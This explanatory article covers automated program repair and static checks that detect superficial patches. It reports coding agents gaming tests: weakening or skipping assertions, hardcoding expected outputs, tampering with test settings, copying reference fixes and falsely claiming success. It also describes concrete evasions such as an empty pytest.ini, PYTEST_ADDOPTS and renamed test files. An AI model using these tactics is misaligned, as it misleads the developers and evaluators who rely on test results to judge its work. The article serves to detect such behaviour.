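# Static checks for superficial fixes in automated program repair: hardcoded outputs, broad exception suppression and edits to test files

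## Program repair, test suites and what a superficial fix is

Automated program repair uses software to write code changes that remove defects. Each change is called a patch, or diff, and consists of the lines added, removed or changed. Nearly all repair tools check their patches by running the project's tests, which are short programs that call the code on chosen inputs and report a failure when the result is wrong. This is quick and needs no human judgement, but a patch can make a failing test pass without removing the defect. Such a patch is called a superficial fix. A genuine repair restores the required behaviour in general, including on inputs that no test uses.

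A three-line Python function is enough to show the problem. It converts a duration into minutes:

```python
def total_minutes(s):
    h, m = s.split(":")
    return int(h) * 60 + int(m)
```

The call `total_minutes("2:15")` splits the string at the colon into "2" and "15" and returns 135. With `total_minutes("1:05:00")`, the split produces three parts, and the function raises an error because Python cannot assign three values to two names. Suppose users do write durations with seconds and the function should ignore them, so the right answer is 65. Someone files an issue (a written bug report) that quotes "1:05:00", and the project now has a failing test and needs a patch.

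### From a failing test to an accepted patch

An automated repair tool receives a defective program and a criterion of correctness, usually a test suite in which some tests pass and at least one fails, and searches for an edited program that passes them all (Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury, *Program Repair*, 2022). Older tools rank the program's lines by suspicion, for instance by how much more often failing tests execute a line than passing tests do. They then list possible edits to the suspicious lines, apply each in turn, run the tests, and stop at the first candidate that passes. Researchers call this "generate and validate". GenProg, the best-known tool of this type, uses an evolutionary search. It keeps a population of program variants, deletes statements or copies in others from elsewhere in the same program, splices variants together, and carries the better-scoring ones into the next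 round. Other tools derive a logical constraint from the tests and synthesise code that satisfies it. In both approaches, the tests are normally the only description of what the program is meant to do.

Language models have since taken over writing candidate patches and, increasingly, running the repair process. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair*, sorted 63 such systems partly by whether a human's script or the model decides the next step. They found no system of the second kind from 2022 or 2023, seven from 2024, and seven more from the first half of 2025. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, describe the usual stages. The system interprets the issue, gathers relevant code and documents, locates the files or lines to change, edits them, and then uses tests and other checks to choose a final patch.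 An agent (a model that can call tools in a loop) may repeat these stages many times, searching the code, running commands, reading the error logs and revising. It can also edit files that a GenProg-style search over program statements never touches, including the tests.

*Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole repair process in Google's FlowAgent, which is in daily use. The agent starts when tests fail on a change that a developer is preparing to submit. It reads the test logs and the developer's diff, then edits, builds and runs tests for at most 100 tool calls or 30 minutes. Before anyone sees the result, the system confirms that the agent's last round included a test run, or runs the tests itself, because a model can falsely report success. The developer then decides whether to apply the patch.

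Between October 2025 and the paper's writing, FlowAgent attempted 781,874 changes and found a passing patch for 421,818 of them. It posted 295,508 of these patches; the rest were out of date by then. Developers opened 65,069 and applied 28,554, so they did not apply more than half of the passing patches they looked at. That share would not be a fair measure of how many patches were bad, though, because some developers retyped a good fix by hand.

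A trial before the launch gives a better measure of quality. Three experienced developers judged the agent's fixes for 195 real failures and found 131 (67%) correct and the other 64 wrong or not quite right.

### The tests that decide

Such a loop uses two kinds of tests. Fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the patch and must pass after it, serve as a proxy for the repair. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing, which guards against a patch that breaks something else. The term "fail-to-pass" comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes), kept those that resolved an issue and also changed test files, and ran the tests before and after each developer's fix. They kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from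 failing to passing. The developer's own fix is the reference patch. To grade a tool, they apply its patch and run the tests, and the issue counts as resolved only if every test passes.

Far fewer tests check the repair than check that earlier functions still work. Only 40% of the tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests. In the rest, a single test checks the whole repair, though it may contain several assertions. A median of 51 further tests per task check for regressions.

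Benchmarks usually hide these tests from the repair tool while it works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presented a human-screened subset of 500 tasks, describes giving the agent the issue and the code, then running the tests once it has finished. The test harness consists of the scripts, settings and environment that run the tests and determine whether the fix passes.

OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on this subset because, according to its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, they increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. On SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI then recommended instead, frontier models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*. The newer benchmark still grades patches by whether new tests pass and existing behaviour is preserved, so how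 reliably a pass indicates a correct fix matters as much as before.

### Four patches for one defect

The genuine repair of `total_minutes` uses the first two parts of the string and ignores any others:

```python
h, m = s.split(":")[:2]
```

A superficial fix can instead put a special case at the top of the function:

```python
if s == "1:05:00":
    return 65
```

Another wraps the old code and hides its error:

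```python
try:
    h, m = s.split(":")
    return int(h) * 60 + int(m)
except Exception:
    return 0
```

The last kind of superficial fix leaves the function unchanged and edits the test, either marking it to be skipped or rewriting it to expect the error.

The table shows how these patches perform on two tests that a developer might have written for the issue, and on an input that the tool was not given.

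| Patch | Test demands the value 65 | Test demands only that nothing is raised | Hidden input "2:10:00" (expected 130) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original code) | fails | fails | raises an error |
| Use the first two parts | passes | passes | 130, correct |
| Special case for "1:05:00" | passes | passes | raises an error |
| `except Exception: return 0` | fails (gets 0) | passes | 0, wrong |
| Skip or rewrite the test | no failure if the harness runs the edited test; fails if it restores the original | same | raises an error |

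A test's assertions therefore determine which superficial fixes can pass it. The exception patch passes only the no-crash test, which is a natural test to write when the issue reports a crash. The special case passes both tests, and no assertion about "1:05:00" alone could catch it. For the edited test, the assertion hardly matters, because the result depends on which copy of the file the harness runs and whether it counts a skip as a success. A pass-to-pass test on "2:15" can't detect any of these fixes, since all four patches return 135.

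Hiding the test does not always hide the input. In one task that OpenAI presents as a good example, `kernS`, a function in a mathematics library, crashed on the string "(2*x)/(x-1)". The issue quotes that string, and the assertion added with the developer's fix checks it. An agent could therefore pass the hidden assertion by special-casing the string from the issue.

Patches like these occur in practice. Among the FlowAgent suggestions that developers declined, Ziftci and colleagues show one that added an "ignore" mark to the failing test and another that put the assertion inside a try/catch block, which hid its failure. In another case they show, the agent replaced "equals 2" in a test with "greater than 2", but the developer wanted "equals 3". The agent was right to change the test, because the developer had changed what the program should do, but the new assertion was too loose.

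### What a passing test is evidence of

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, call a patch plausible if the patched program passes every test in the suite, and correct if it "fixes and only fixes the bug". Researchers have known since at least 2015 that a plausible patch can be incorrect. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) judged the overwhelming majority of the patches reported for three early tools to be incorrect.

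Adding tests narrows the gap but doesn't close it. For example, a patch that strips a trailing ":00" from the string before splitting it returns 65 for "1:05:00" and 130 for "2:10:00", so it passes every test in the table, including the hidden input. But it still raises an error on "2:10:45", and it breaks "2:00", which used to work. Passing a test is evidence only about the behaviour that test exercises, so any conclusion about other behaviour is an inference.

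*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets out what that inference requires. It reviews 33 studies and audits and codes them along five dimensions of evidence.

Test provenance and exposure covers where a test came from and what the repair tool learned of it. Under their rule, a test counts as visible if its pass-or-fail verdict guides the choice of patch, even if its code stays secret. If an agent can submit repeated versions of `total_minutes` and learn each time whether "2:10:00" passed, that input no longer provides independent evidence. In one experiment they review, 50 of 229 patches (21.8%) that passed model-written tests failed the withheld ones. After further rounds of refinement against the model-written tests, the figure was 64 of 251 (25.5%), a modest rise in a single setup.

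The behavioural scope of a test suite is the range of inputs and properties that its tests sample. A suite whose only inputs are "2:15" and "1:05:00" shows only how the program handles those two strings. In an audit of 877 plausible patches for SWE-bench Verified, running all the developers' tests instead of the benchmark's selection showed that 68 of the patches were wrong.

A test also needs an oracle, the source of its expected answer. The 65 in the example comes from the stated requirement. If it came from running the reference patch instead, the test might enforce incidental behavior of that patch and reject a valid alternative. If the model that wrote the patch also wrote the test, the same misreading of the issue could affect both.

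Execution integrity concerns what actually ran. A careless test harness can fail to distinguish between a skipped test, a timeout and a pass. Wu and colleagues describe an early repair experiment on PHP in which the patched interpreter helped judge its own tests. They also cite a more recent audit in which correcting only the program that reads the test logs changed the outcome for 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

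The last dimension, label adjudication, covers who decides whether a patch is correct and how disputes are handled. When 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgements per patch, the judgements were unanimous for only 118. Accuracy figures for methods that detect bad patches depend on such labels, so they share some of the labels' uncertainty.

The five dimensions do not add up to a score, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a broad test suite is of little use if the harness skipped it. The scheme has had little testing. Its creators coded the studies themselves, without separate blinded raters, and have not measured whether other people would code them the same way. It can still be useful as a list of questions to ask about a claimed repair.

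### Reading the patch instead of running it

A programmer who sees `if s == "1:05:00": return 65` in a diff can become suspicious without running another test. A static check automates this kind of reading. It is a rule that a program applies to the text or structure of code without running the code. Some rules need only text, such as the list of files that a patch changes. Others need a syntax tree, which a parser builds from source code, with a node for each statement and expression. In the tree for the special case, an `if` node contains a comparison between the parameter `s` and a constant string, as well as a return statement with the constant 65. The tree for the exception patch has a `try` node with a handler for `Exception` that returns the constant 0. Spacing and comments don't affect these structures, so a rule that checks the tree is less likely to break by accident than a search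 for a particular string.

A flag from such a check can inform a reviewer or feed a gate, a rule that prevents a flagged repair from counting as successful. A gate can err by rejecting a genuine repair, called a false rejection, or by accepting a superficial fix, called a miss. The ":00" patch above would probably be a miss, since ordinary code often strips suffixes.

Precision and recall measure these errors. Precision is the share of flagged patches that are superficial, and recall is the share of superficial patches that the check flags. In an invented batch of 100 plausible patches, 20 are superficial. If a check flags 16 patches and 12 of those are superficial, its precision is 12/16, or 75%, and its recall is 12/20, or 60%. A gate that rejected every flagged patch would block four genuine repairs and accept eight superficial fixes.

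The repair literature also uses "precision" to measure repair tools themselves, not checks on their output. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) calculates it by dividing the number of bugs a tool patched correctly by the number for which it found a plausible patch.

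## How a patch can pass its tests without repairing the defect

Before 2015, GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in C programs. Reports on two other C repair tools claimed repairs for all 24 defects tried by RSRepair, which searches at random instead of evolving its patches, and for 54 of the 105 tried by AE, which tries to avoid testing equivalent patches twice. Qi and colleagues then applied the published patches, recompiled the programs, ran them on the original test inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. For 37 of GenProg's 55 defects, 14 of RSRepair's 24 and 27 of AE's 54, none of the patches they examined gave correct outputs even on those inputs.

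The tools were supposed to accept only patches that passed every test, so the fault was in the scripts that decided whether a test had passed. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, the number a program returns to report whether it ended normally. A patched program could write a ruined image, exit with code 0 and pass. Of GenProg's 155 accepted patches for libtiff, 137 failed once someone compared the outputs.

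PHP's developers wrote their test script in PHP, and GenProg's harness ran that script with the interpreter it had just patched, so a patch could change the behaviour of the script that tested it. The harness also read only the upper eight bits of the script's exit status. After a normal exit those bits hold the exit code, but after a crash they are zero, because the operating system records the crash in the lower bits. If a patch broke the interpreter badly enough to crash the test script, the harness therefore counted it as a pass. Of the 28 PHP defects that GenProg had supposedly repaired, only 5 had a patch that actually passed the tests.

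### Deleted functionality

Among the patches that did pass, Qi and colleagues found correct repairs for only two defects from GenProg, two from RSRepair and three from AE. Most of the rest looked complicated but were equivalent to a single deletion, either removing one statement or block or inserting a `return` or `exit` so that later code never runs. This was true of 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27.

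Kali is a repair tool that can only remove functionality, built to test how far deletion alone could go. It ranks the program's statements by how likely they are to cause the defect, then tries three kinds of edit on them. It first forces `if` conditions to be always true or always false, then inserts early returns with a fixed value such as 0 or -1, then removes statements. Although Kali can't write new logic, it did at least as well on the same 105 defects as AE and GenProg, which can. Kali and AE each found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for 2.

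An invented booking function shows why this works. It should accept a booking for all the free seats, but a wrong comparison refuses it:

```diff
 def book(n, free):
-    if n >= free:        # the defect: should be n > free
-        raise ValueError("not enough seats")
     reserve(n)
```

Suppose a booking program's capacity check wrongly rejects a request for all ten of ten seats, and a test fails as a result. Deleting the check makes that test pass, and no other test fails unless one tries to book eleven seats. Qi and colleagues often saw this pattern, in which only one test exercises a feature and the patch removes the feature. One libtiff patch removed a faulty check for integer overflow, which reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code. A patch for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress non-empty files.

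Better tests ruled out these patches but did not lead GenProg to correct ones. When Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with corrected scripts and extra tests, it found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added another test for each defect, GenProg found no more patches.

A patch that only deletes code can be a correct repair. For two of the three defects that Kali repaired correctly, the developer's patch also just deleted an `if` statement. In *Understanding and Improving Automatic Program Repair*, Ginelli examined why deletions pass, using 48 failed builds for which jKali, a Java version of Kali, had found a passing patch. Earlier research had concentrated on weak test suites as the explanation. Ginelli's classification adds correct deletions, incorrect tests, flaky tests (which pass or fail unpredictably) and "rottening" tests, which pass because the deletion keeps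 their assertions from running.

A diff shows which lines a patch removed, but not whether they were needed. An inserted `return` is even harder to spot, because it appears as an added line but stops the code below it from running.

### Hardcoded answers and special-cased inputs

A model can write new code, which gives it other ways to satisfy a test. The special case in the `total_minutes` example, `if s == "1:05:00": return 65`, is one. A more thorough version replaces the whole calculation with a table of the tested answers:

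```python
KNOWN = {"2:15": 135, "1:05:00": 65}

def total_minutes(s):
    return KNOWN[s]
```

Both tests pass because the function returns exactly what they expect, and every other input raises an error. Here the patch gives itself away: it contains the tests' inputs and expected outputs as constants. A less direct version leaves less to find:

```python
if len(s) == 7:
    return 65
```

The test passes because its input, "1:05:00", has seven characters. "2:10:00" also has seven characters, so the function now returns 65 for it instead of 130. The patch shares only one constant with the test, the expected answer of 65.

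*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a study of how to check coding agents' work, describes special cases that depend on a local file path or on the name of a fixture, meaning the data or objects prepared for a test. Such a condition can detect that a test is running and change the program's behaviour. A reader or a rule can identify it from the code only by recognising the path or name.

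### Suppressed exceptions and other repairs at the symptom

The earlier `except Exception: return 0` patch passed only the no-crash test, but such a patch can also pass a test that checks a value if the expected value equals the default it returns. The broad handler is easy to detect in the syntax tree, but a server that must survive a bad request may legitimately contain the same structure.

The same behaviour does not need an exception handler, however:

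```python
if s.count(":") != 1:
    return 0
```

For "1:05:00" this guard returns the same wrong 0, and the no-crash test passes. The guard is structured like ordinary input validation, so one can identify it as superficial only by knowing that durations with seconds are valid.

In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) gave 178 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects to their own agent, Kumushi, and to OpenAI's Codex, both running the same model. A patch counted as plausible only if it stopped the reported crash, passed the project's tests and stopped every related crash found in 12 hours of fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of mutated inputs. Three raters judged each of the 305 plausible patches without knowing which agent had written it. By majority vote, 248 repaired the root cause and 57 treated only a symptom.

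The researchers sorted the 57 symptom fixes into nine strategies:

| Strategy | What the patch does | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Crash-site guard | Adds a check right where the crash occurs and leaves the bad data intact | 20 |
| Downstream guard | Protects one caller or user of the faulty code, so that others can still trigger the defect | 9 |
| Value masking | Clamps, pads or replaces the bad value | 8 |
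| Corrupt-state tolerance | Detects or tolerates corrupted state after it has arisen | 8 |
| Trigger block | Blocks the one observed form of input | 3 |
| Incomplete coverage | Fixes one crash location and leaves another path to the same defect | 3 |
| Lifetime masking | Keeps an object in memory to avoid a crash, without correcting who should free it | 3 |
| Wrong location | Edits code that did not cause the crash, or fixes a different defect | 2 |
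| Ineffective guard | Adds a check that cannot fire or that tests the wrong condition | 1 |

Codex and Kumushi both patched a defect in libsndfile, an audio library, Codex with the most common strategy and Kumushi with a root-cause fix. When a sound file's header declares an impossible block size, the decoding loop writes past the end of a buffer. Codex put bounds checks inside the loop, while Kumushi made the library reject the file when it reads the header. Both patches stop the crash, but only Kumushi's keeps the impossible size out of the rest of the program.

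The location of a patch alone does not show whether it fixes the symptom or the root cause. In libxml2, an XML parser, the agents Codex and Kumushi edited the same spot, where the code moves a cursor back by one character and can step outside its buffer. Codex added a guard that worked only after the parser had recorded that it was at the end of its input. Kumushi limited the step itself, so the cursor could not leave the buffer in any state. The raters called Codex's patch a symptom fix and Kumushi's a root-cause fix.

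Wang and colleagues suggest that an automated checker could catch many symptom fixes by comparing the places a patch edits with a ranking of functions likely to contain the cause, but they haven't built one. It would need evidence from running the program as well as the patch text, and it would probably struggle with the libxml2 pair. The human labels are also open to dispute, since two raters agreed on 81% of judgements for Codex's patches and 86% for Kumushi's.

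### Edits to the tests

An agent that can edit any file can also change what the tests require. It can weaken an assertion, change the expected output, mark a test as skipped or expected to fail, or delete the test. Some tests compare the program's output with a stored result in a separate "golden file" or snapshot, and rewriting that file has the same effect as rewriting an assertion.

A weakened assertion often goes with a superficial change to the program. The exception patch fails the test that expects 65, unless it also contains this:

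```diff
-    assert total_minutes("1:05:00") == 65
+    assert total_minutes("1:05:00") >= 0
```

The test now passes because 0 satisfies the new condition. Changing the expected value to 0 would also make it pass. These edits, like the skipped test in the earlier example, work only if the harness does not restore the original tests.

Edits to tests are the easiest item in the catalogue to detect, since the list of changed files usually reveals them, but that list doesn't show whether an edit was wrong. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) records how developers eventually dealt with failed builds where deleting code had made the tests pass. In several cases the test itself was at fault and the developers corrected its data or code, so a rule forbidding all edits to tests would have ruled out the genuine repair.

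### Changes to the test harness

A patch can also leave the tests intact but change how the harness runs them. Test settings control which tests run, how long each may take, whether a failed test is retried and which dependency versions the project uses. Changing any of these settings can remove a failing test from the run or alter its result. *The Verification Horizon* groups such edits as evaluation-harness tampering.

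Most settings are in a few known files, so an edit to them is visible in the patch text, but its purpose may be unclear. In one of the Qwen Team's examples, an agent working on the web browser qutebrowser planned a marker that would skip certain tests on versions of an underlying library that lacked a feature. The marker could be a way to avoid the tests or a sensible way to handle old versions, and the paper notes the need to tell the two apart.

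Patches can also affect the test harness without editing its files, so a rule based on file names would not flag them. GenProg's PHP patches edited only the interpreter, but some of them changed the test verdict because the interpreter ran the test script. Ordinary program code can have this effect whenever it runs in the same process as the tests or produces the output that the harness reads to determine the result.

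### Copied solutions

An agent working on a defect from a public project may be able to find the developer's fix online, or in the project's version history if the benchmark's creators left later changes there. If the agent copies it, the tests pass because the patch is the same as the developer's fix, or close to it.

Unlike the other entries, this one may involve a genuine repair, and a project that only wants the defect gone may have no complaint. The pass becomes misleading when someone counts it as evidence of what the tool can do, since the tool has shown that it can find a solution rather than work one out. Detecting this requires the log of the agent's commands and web requests, because the text of the patch doesn't reveal where the fix came from. Even a close match with the reference patch proves little when the natural fix is one line long, such as adding `[:2]` to the split in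 `total_minutes`.

### How often agents show these behaviours

The Qwen Team used such logs to look for seven behaviours that could let an agent pass tests without ordinary debugging. It used an automated review to label attempts by its Qwen-Turbo model on software tasks drawn from public projects. Of all attempts, 60.0% passed their tests.

| Behaviour | What it covers | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
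|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-test overfitting | Code specialised to visible tests, sample inputs or expected strings | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Repository-history mining | Searching local version history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Evaluator-aware patching | Choosing edits by reasoning about hidden tests or how grading works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | Changing test settings or the environment instead of the software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
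| External fix lookup | Searching outside sources for details of the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Solution artifact retrieval | Fetching or applying an explicit solution, such as the developer's diff | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Test-oracle tampering | Changing tests, stored outputs, assertions or skips | 3.7% | 47.3% |

The paper calls these behaviours "hacking-susceptible", and its labels are broad, so the shares do not measure how often agents cheated. Its example of test-oracle tampering is an agent that created a new test file to reproduce a defect in Django, a web framework. Under its instructions, the agent did not have to modify the tests, and the new file could have contaminated the evaluation if it stayed there, but it did not weaken any existing test.

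Attempts that involved tampering passed less often than average. The Qwen Team attributes this to its earlier work on closing known leaks, which included removing later commits from the version histories. Another explanation may be that agents turn to the tests and settings when a task is already going badly. The figures don't show which explanation is right, and no correlation between a behaviour and passing is strong (the largest is -0.11). Fetching a ready-made solution had the highest pass rate, as expected if the solution was correct.

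### What the three static checks can reach

The checks in the following sections look for edits to tests and test settings, for hardcoded outputs and special-cased inputs, and for broad exception suppression. Of the seven behaviours the Qwen Team describes, test-oracle tampering, harness tampering and visible-test overfitting can leave such changes in a patch. The other four are visible mainly in the agent's log.

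Static checks are less able to detect symptom fixes. Of Wang and colleagues' nine strategies, only the trigger block clearly resembles a special-cased input, and it accounts for 3 of the 57 patches. Some value masking might also appear as a suspicious constant. The crash-site and downstream guards, which make up 29 of the 57, mostly look like checks that careful programmers routinely write.

| How the patch passes | Check that can reach it | What the patch text leaves open |
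|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded answer | Hardcoded outputs | Whether the constant belongs to the real requirement |
| Special-cased input | Special-cased inputs, if the condition contains a recognisable test value | Indirect conditions, such as the length of a string |
| Deleted functionality | None | Whether anyone needed the deleted code |
| Broad exception suppression | Exception suppression | Whether the program should continue after the error |
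| Other repair at the symptom | None, apart from some trigger blocks and masked values | Where the bad data came from |
| Weakened assertion or changed expected output | Edits to tests | Whether the old expectation was wrong |
| Skipped or deleted test | Edits to tests | Whether the test was obsolete |
| Changed test settings | Edits to test settings, if the rule covers the file | Whether the change was needed for compatibility |
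| Program code that alters the harness's result | None in general | What happens when the tests run |
| Copied solution | None | Where the patch came from |

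## Detecting edits to tests and test settings

The list of changed files reveals most edits to tests, but such edits are too common to be suspicious on their own. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 6,728 patches from 18 models. All the patches had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, and 81.5% of them edited a test file, often to add new tests. A useful check must therefore identify edits that make a test easier to pass or stop it from running.

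### Recording the starting state

Before the agent starts, the check computes a hash, a short code that changes whenever a file's contents change, for every file in the project. It stores the hashes and a copy of the files where the agent can't alter them. When the agent has finished, the check hashes every file again and compares the two lists. A path with a different hash is a changed file, a path only in the second list is an added file, and a path only in the first is a deleted file. If a deleted file and an added file have the same hash, the agent renamed the file. If the agent also edited the renamed file, the hashes differ, so the check has to compare the contents for similarity.

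Renaming a file can disable its tests without changing their code. By default, pytest, a widely used Python test runner, collects tests only from files named `test_*.py` or `*_test.py`. If `test_minutes.py` is renamed to `minutes_checks.py`, pytest silently stops running its tests.

A version-control diff would produce nearly the same lists, but an agent with shell access can tamper with the version-control data. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a report on training a small coding agent, includes such tampering in its rubric for judging reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the task. The rubric also covers changes outside the project's files. Python automatically runs `sitecustomize.py` when it starts, and pytest adds the contents of the `PYTEST_ADDOPTS` environment variable to its command line. Either can change which tests run, so the snapshot should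 include the Python installation and the environment variables.

The snapshot should come after the setup scripts have run. In about 200 of 220 patches for Sphinx, a documentation generator, Kim and colleagues found identical changes to `setup.py` and `tox.ini`, including options for pytest. These changes were already in the prepared container, so the agents hadn't made them. Comparing the final files with Sphinx's public source code would have wrongly attributed the changes to the agent in nearly every case.

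### Deciding which files affect the tests

The check then sorts the altered files into tests, fixtures, expected-output files, test settings and everything else, starting with their paths. Goel and colleagues count a file as a test if it is in the benchmark's test patch, if it is in a directory with a name such as `tests` or `testdata`, or if its name matches a pattern such as `test_*.py`, `*_test.go` or `conftest.py` (a file of shared fixtures and settings that pytest loads automatically). They class other files ending in `.txt` or `.md` as documentation and most JSON, YAML and TOML files as configuration.

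Those rules were good enough for their purpose, which was counting kinds of edits. A check for superficial fixes needs more than file paths, for several reasons.

Test directories also contain helper code, and about 15% of the test edits that Goel and colleagues counted changed helpers or fixtures, not tests. If ten tests call a helper, `check_minutes(text, expected)`, and an agent deletes the comparison inside it, all ten pass. Their own lines are unchanged, so a check that looks only at those lines misses the edit. A check can also mistake a legitimate repair for a test edit. `django/test/testcases.py` looks like a test file, but it contains testing tools that Django provides to its users, and a defect in those tools needs a repair there. Kim and colleagues instruct their judges not to treat a patch to that file as test-only.

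Some tests are written inside source files. Rust programmers often put unit tests at the bottom of the file they test, and Python's doctests are examples in a function's documentation string, with the expected output written underneath. Goel and colleagues class Python edits that change only documentation strings, comments or formatting as non-semantic. If a detector used that rule, an agent could change the expected output in a doctest and the detector would class the edit as non-semantic.

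A deliberate change to a page layout can alter hundreds of snapshots of expected output, and test tools usually offer a command that regenerates them all. File paths correctly identify these snapshots but don't show whether the new output is right, because the command records wrong output too. The rules above would classify a stored result outside the test directories, such as `examples/expected.txt`, as documentation.

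Settings files often hold more than test options. `pyproject.toml`, for example, can also hold a project's name, dependencies and formatting rules, so the check has to parse the file and compare only the entries that affect which tests run or what counts as a pass. Kim and colleagues exempt options that only change the report, such as `-v` for more detailed output. The check also has to cover added settings files, because pytest gives `pytest.ini` priority over the other places it looks for options, even if the file is empty. An agent can therefore turn off a project's pytest options by adding an empty `pytest.ini`.

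`pytest --collect-only` lists every test that pytest would run under the project's current settings. A check can compare the lists from before and after the repair to find tests that have disappeared, whether through deletion, renaming or a changed setting. This isn't strictly a static check, because pytest builds the list by importing the test files, which runs their top-level code. A checker that must not run any code has to read the settings and apply pytest's naming rules itself.

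### Comparing the old and new tests

For each test in the old list, the check compares the old syntax tree with the new one:

```text
before = snapshot()            # after setup, before the agent starts
run_agent()
after = snapshot()

for each file that was changed, added, deleted or renamed:
    kind = classify(file)      # by path, contents and the runner's rules
    if kind is "test setting" and an entry that affects tests differs:
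        flag "test settings changed"
    if kind is "expected output" and the file existed before:
        flag "stored output changed"
    if kind is "fixture or helper" and the file existed before:
        flag "shared test code changed"

old = collect_tests(before)    # test name -> syntax tree
new = collect_tests(after)

for each name in old:
    if name is not in new:
        flag "test no longer collected"; continue
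    if new[name] has a skip or expected-failure mark that old[name] lacks:
        flag "new skip mark"
    for each assertion a in old[name]:
        b = the assertion in new[name] that checks the same call
        if there is no b:                  flag "assertion removed"
        else if b is newly inside try/if:  flag "assertion may not count"
        else if b.operator is looser:      flag "looser comparison"
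        else if b.expected != a.expected:  flag "expected value changed"
```

The check pairs assertions by the call they examine, so it doesn't flag reordered assertions. An operator is looser if it usually accepts more results, as when `==` is replaced by `>=` or by a test that the result isn't empty.

Suppose `tests/test_minutes.py` contains these tests:

```python
def test_hours_minutes():
    assert total_minutes("2:15") == 135

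def test_seconds():
    assert total_minutes("1:05:00") == 65
```

An agent submits the earlier exception patch and relaxes the last assertion to `>= 0`. The hashes show two changed files, and the path rules classify one as a test. Both test names are still in the new list, and the old and new trees for `test_hours_minutes` are identical. In `test_seconds`, the old and new assertions both test `total_minutes("1:05:00")`, so the check pairs them. The comparison node has changed from `== 65` to `>= 0`, which the check reports as a looser comparison.

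Here is what it reports for some other edits to the same file:

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| `== 65` becomes `== 0` | expected value changed |
| `@pytest.mark.skip` above `test_seconds` | new skip mark |
| File renamed to `minutes_checks.py` | both tests no longer collected |
| A second `test_seconds`, with no assertion, added at the end | assertion removed |
| New test that "2:10:45" gives 130 | no flag |
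| `== 65` becomes `== 60 + 5` | expected value changed (a false alarm) |
| A line in `test_seconds` replaces `total_minutes` with a stand-in that returns 65 | no flag (a miss) |

The check compares whole tests, not just the lines in the diff, so that it can catch edits like the duplicate `test_seconds`. When a Python file defines the same name twice, the second definition replaces the first, so the agent removed an assertion even though its diff only adds lines.

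The false alarm is easy to fix, since a program can work out `60 + 5` without running the project. The stand-in, which programmers call a mock, is harder to handle because they also use mocks legitimately to avoid contacting a real server or database during a test. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of coding agents' commits to tests add mocks, compared with 26% of other commits to tests. Flagging every new mock would therefore often flag ordinary work. A narrower rule could look for mocks that replace the function under test, but it would first have to identify that function.

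### Recognising weak assertions in new tests

A new test has no earlier version to compare with. It can hide an existing failure only if it replaces another test or changes shared state. But an agent may present it as evidence that the repair works, and a test that can't fail provides no such evidence.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, built a linter (a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code) for this problem. In their benchmark, models have to rebuild a program from scratch, and an agent writes the tests by running the original program and recording what it does. Many such tests turned out to be trivial. The linter reads each test's code and applies 21 rules, 14 of which have high severity because a test that matches them would probably pass an obviously wrong program. These are some of the rules:

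| Pattern | Why the assertion is weak | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| No assertion, or `assert True` | Nothing can fail except by crashing | high |
| Only checks that the exit code is 0 | Any program that ends normally passes | high |
| `assert A or B` | Accepts either outcome | high |
| Assertion inside an `if` with no `else` | Skips the check when the condition is false | high |
| `except` followed by `pass` | Swallows the failed assertion | high |
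| Looks for text shorter than 15 characters | May match by accident | high |
| Test writes the stored result it then reads | Compares the output with itself | high |
| Only checks that a file exists | Ignores the contents | medium |
| Only says what the output must not contain | Empty output may pass | medium |

The agent had to revise the flagged tests. Yang and colleagues also ran the tests against the original program and against a dummy, and they discarded any test that the original failed or the dummy passed. With the linter and this feedback in the writing loop, the average share of tests that the dummy passed fell from 18.5% to 3.7%. Four strong models had pass rates 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the new tests, but their ranking stayed the same. These figures measure the linter and the test runs together, so they don't show how much the linter would achieve alone.

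The rules are too strict for a gate. Applied literally, they would flag two tests that Yang and colleagues present as examples. One damages a compressed file and asserts that the compression program's integrity test then returns an error code. It checks only exit codes, but the exit code is the behaviour being tested. The other queries a small database and looks for the name "Bob", which is the right answer even though it is shorter than 15 characters. An agent can easily respond to a flag by writing a more detailed test, whereas a gate would reject the repair.

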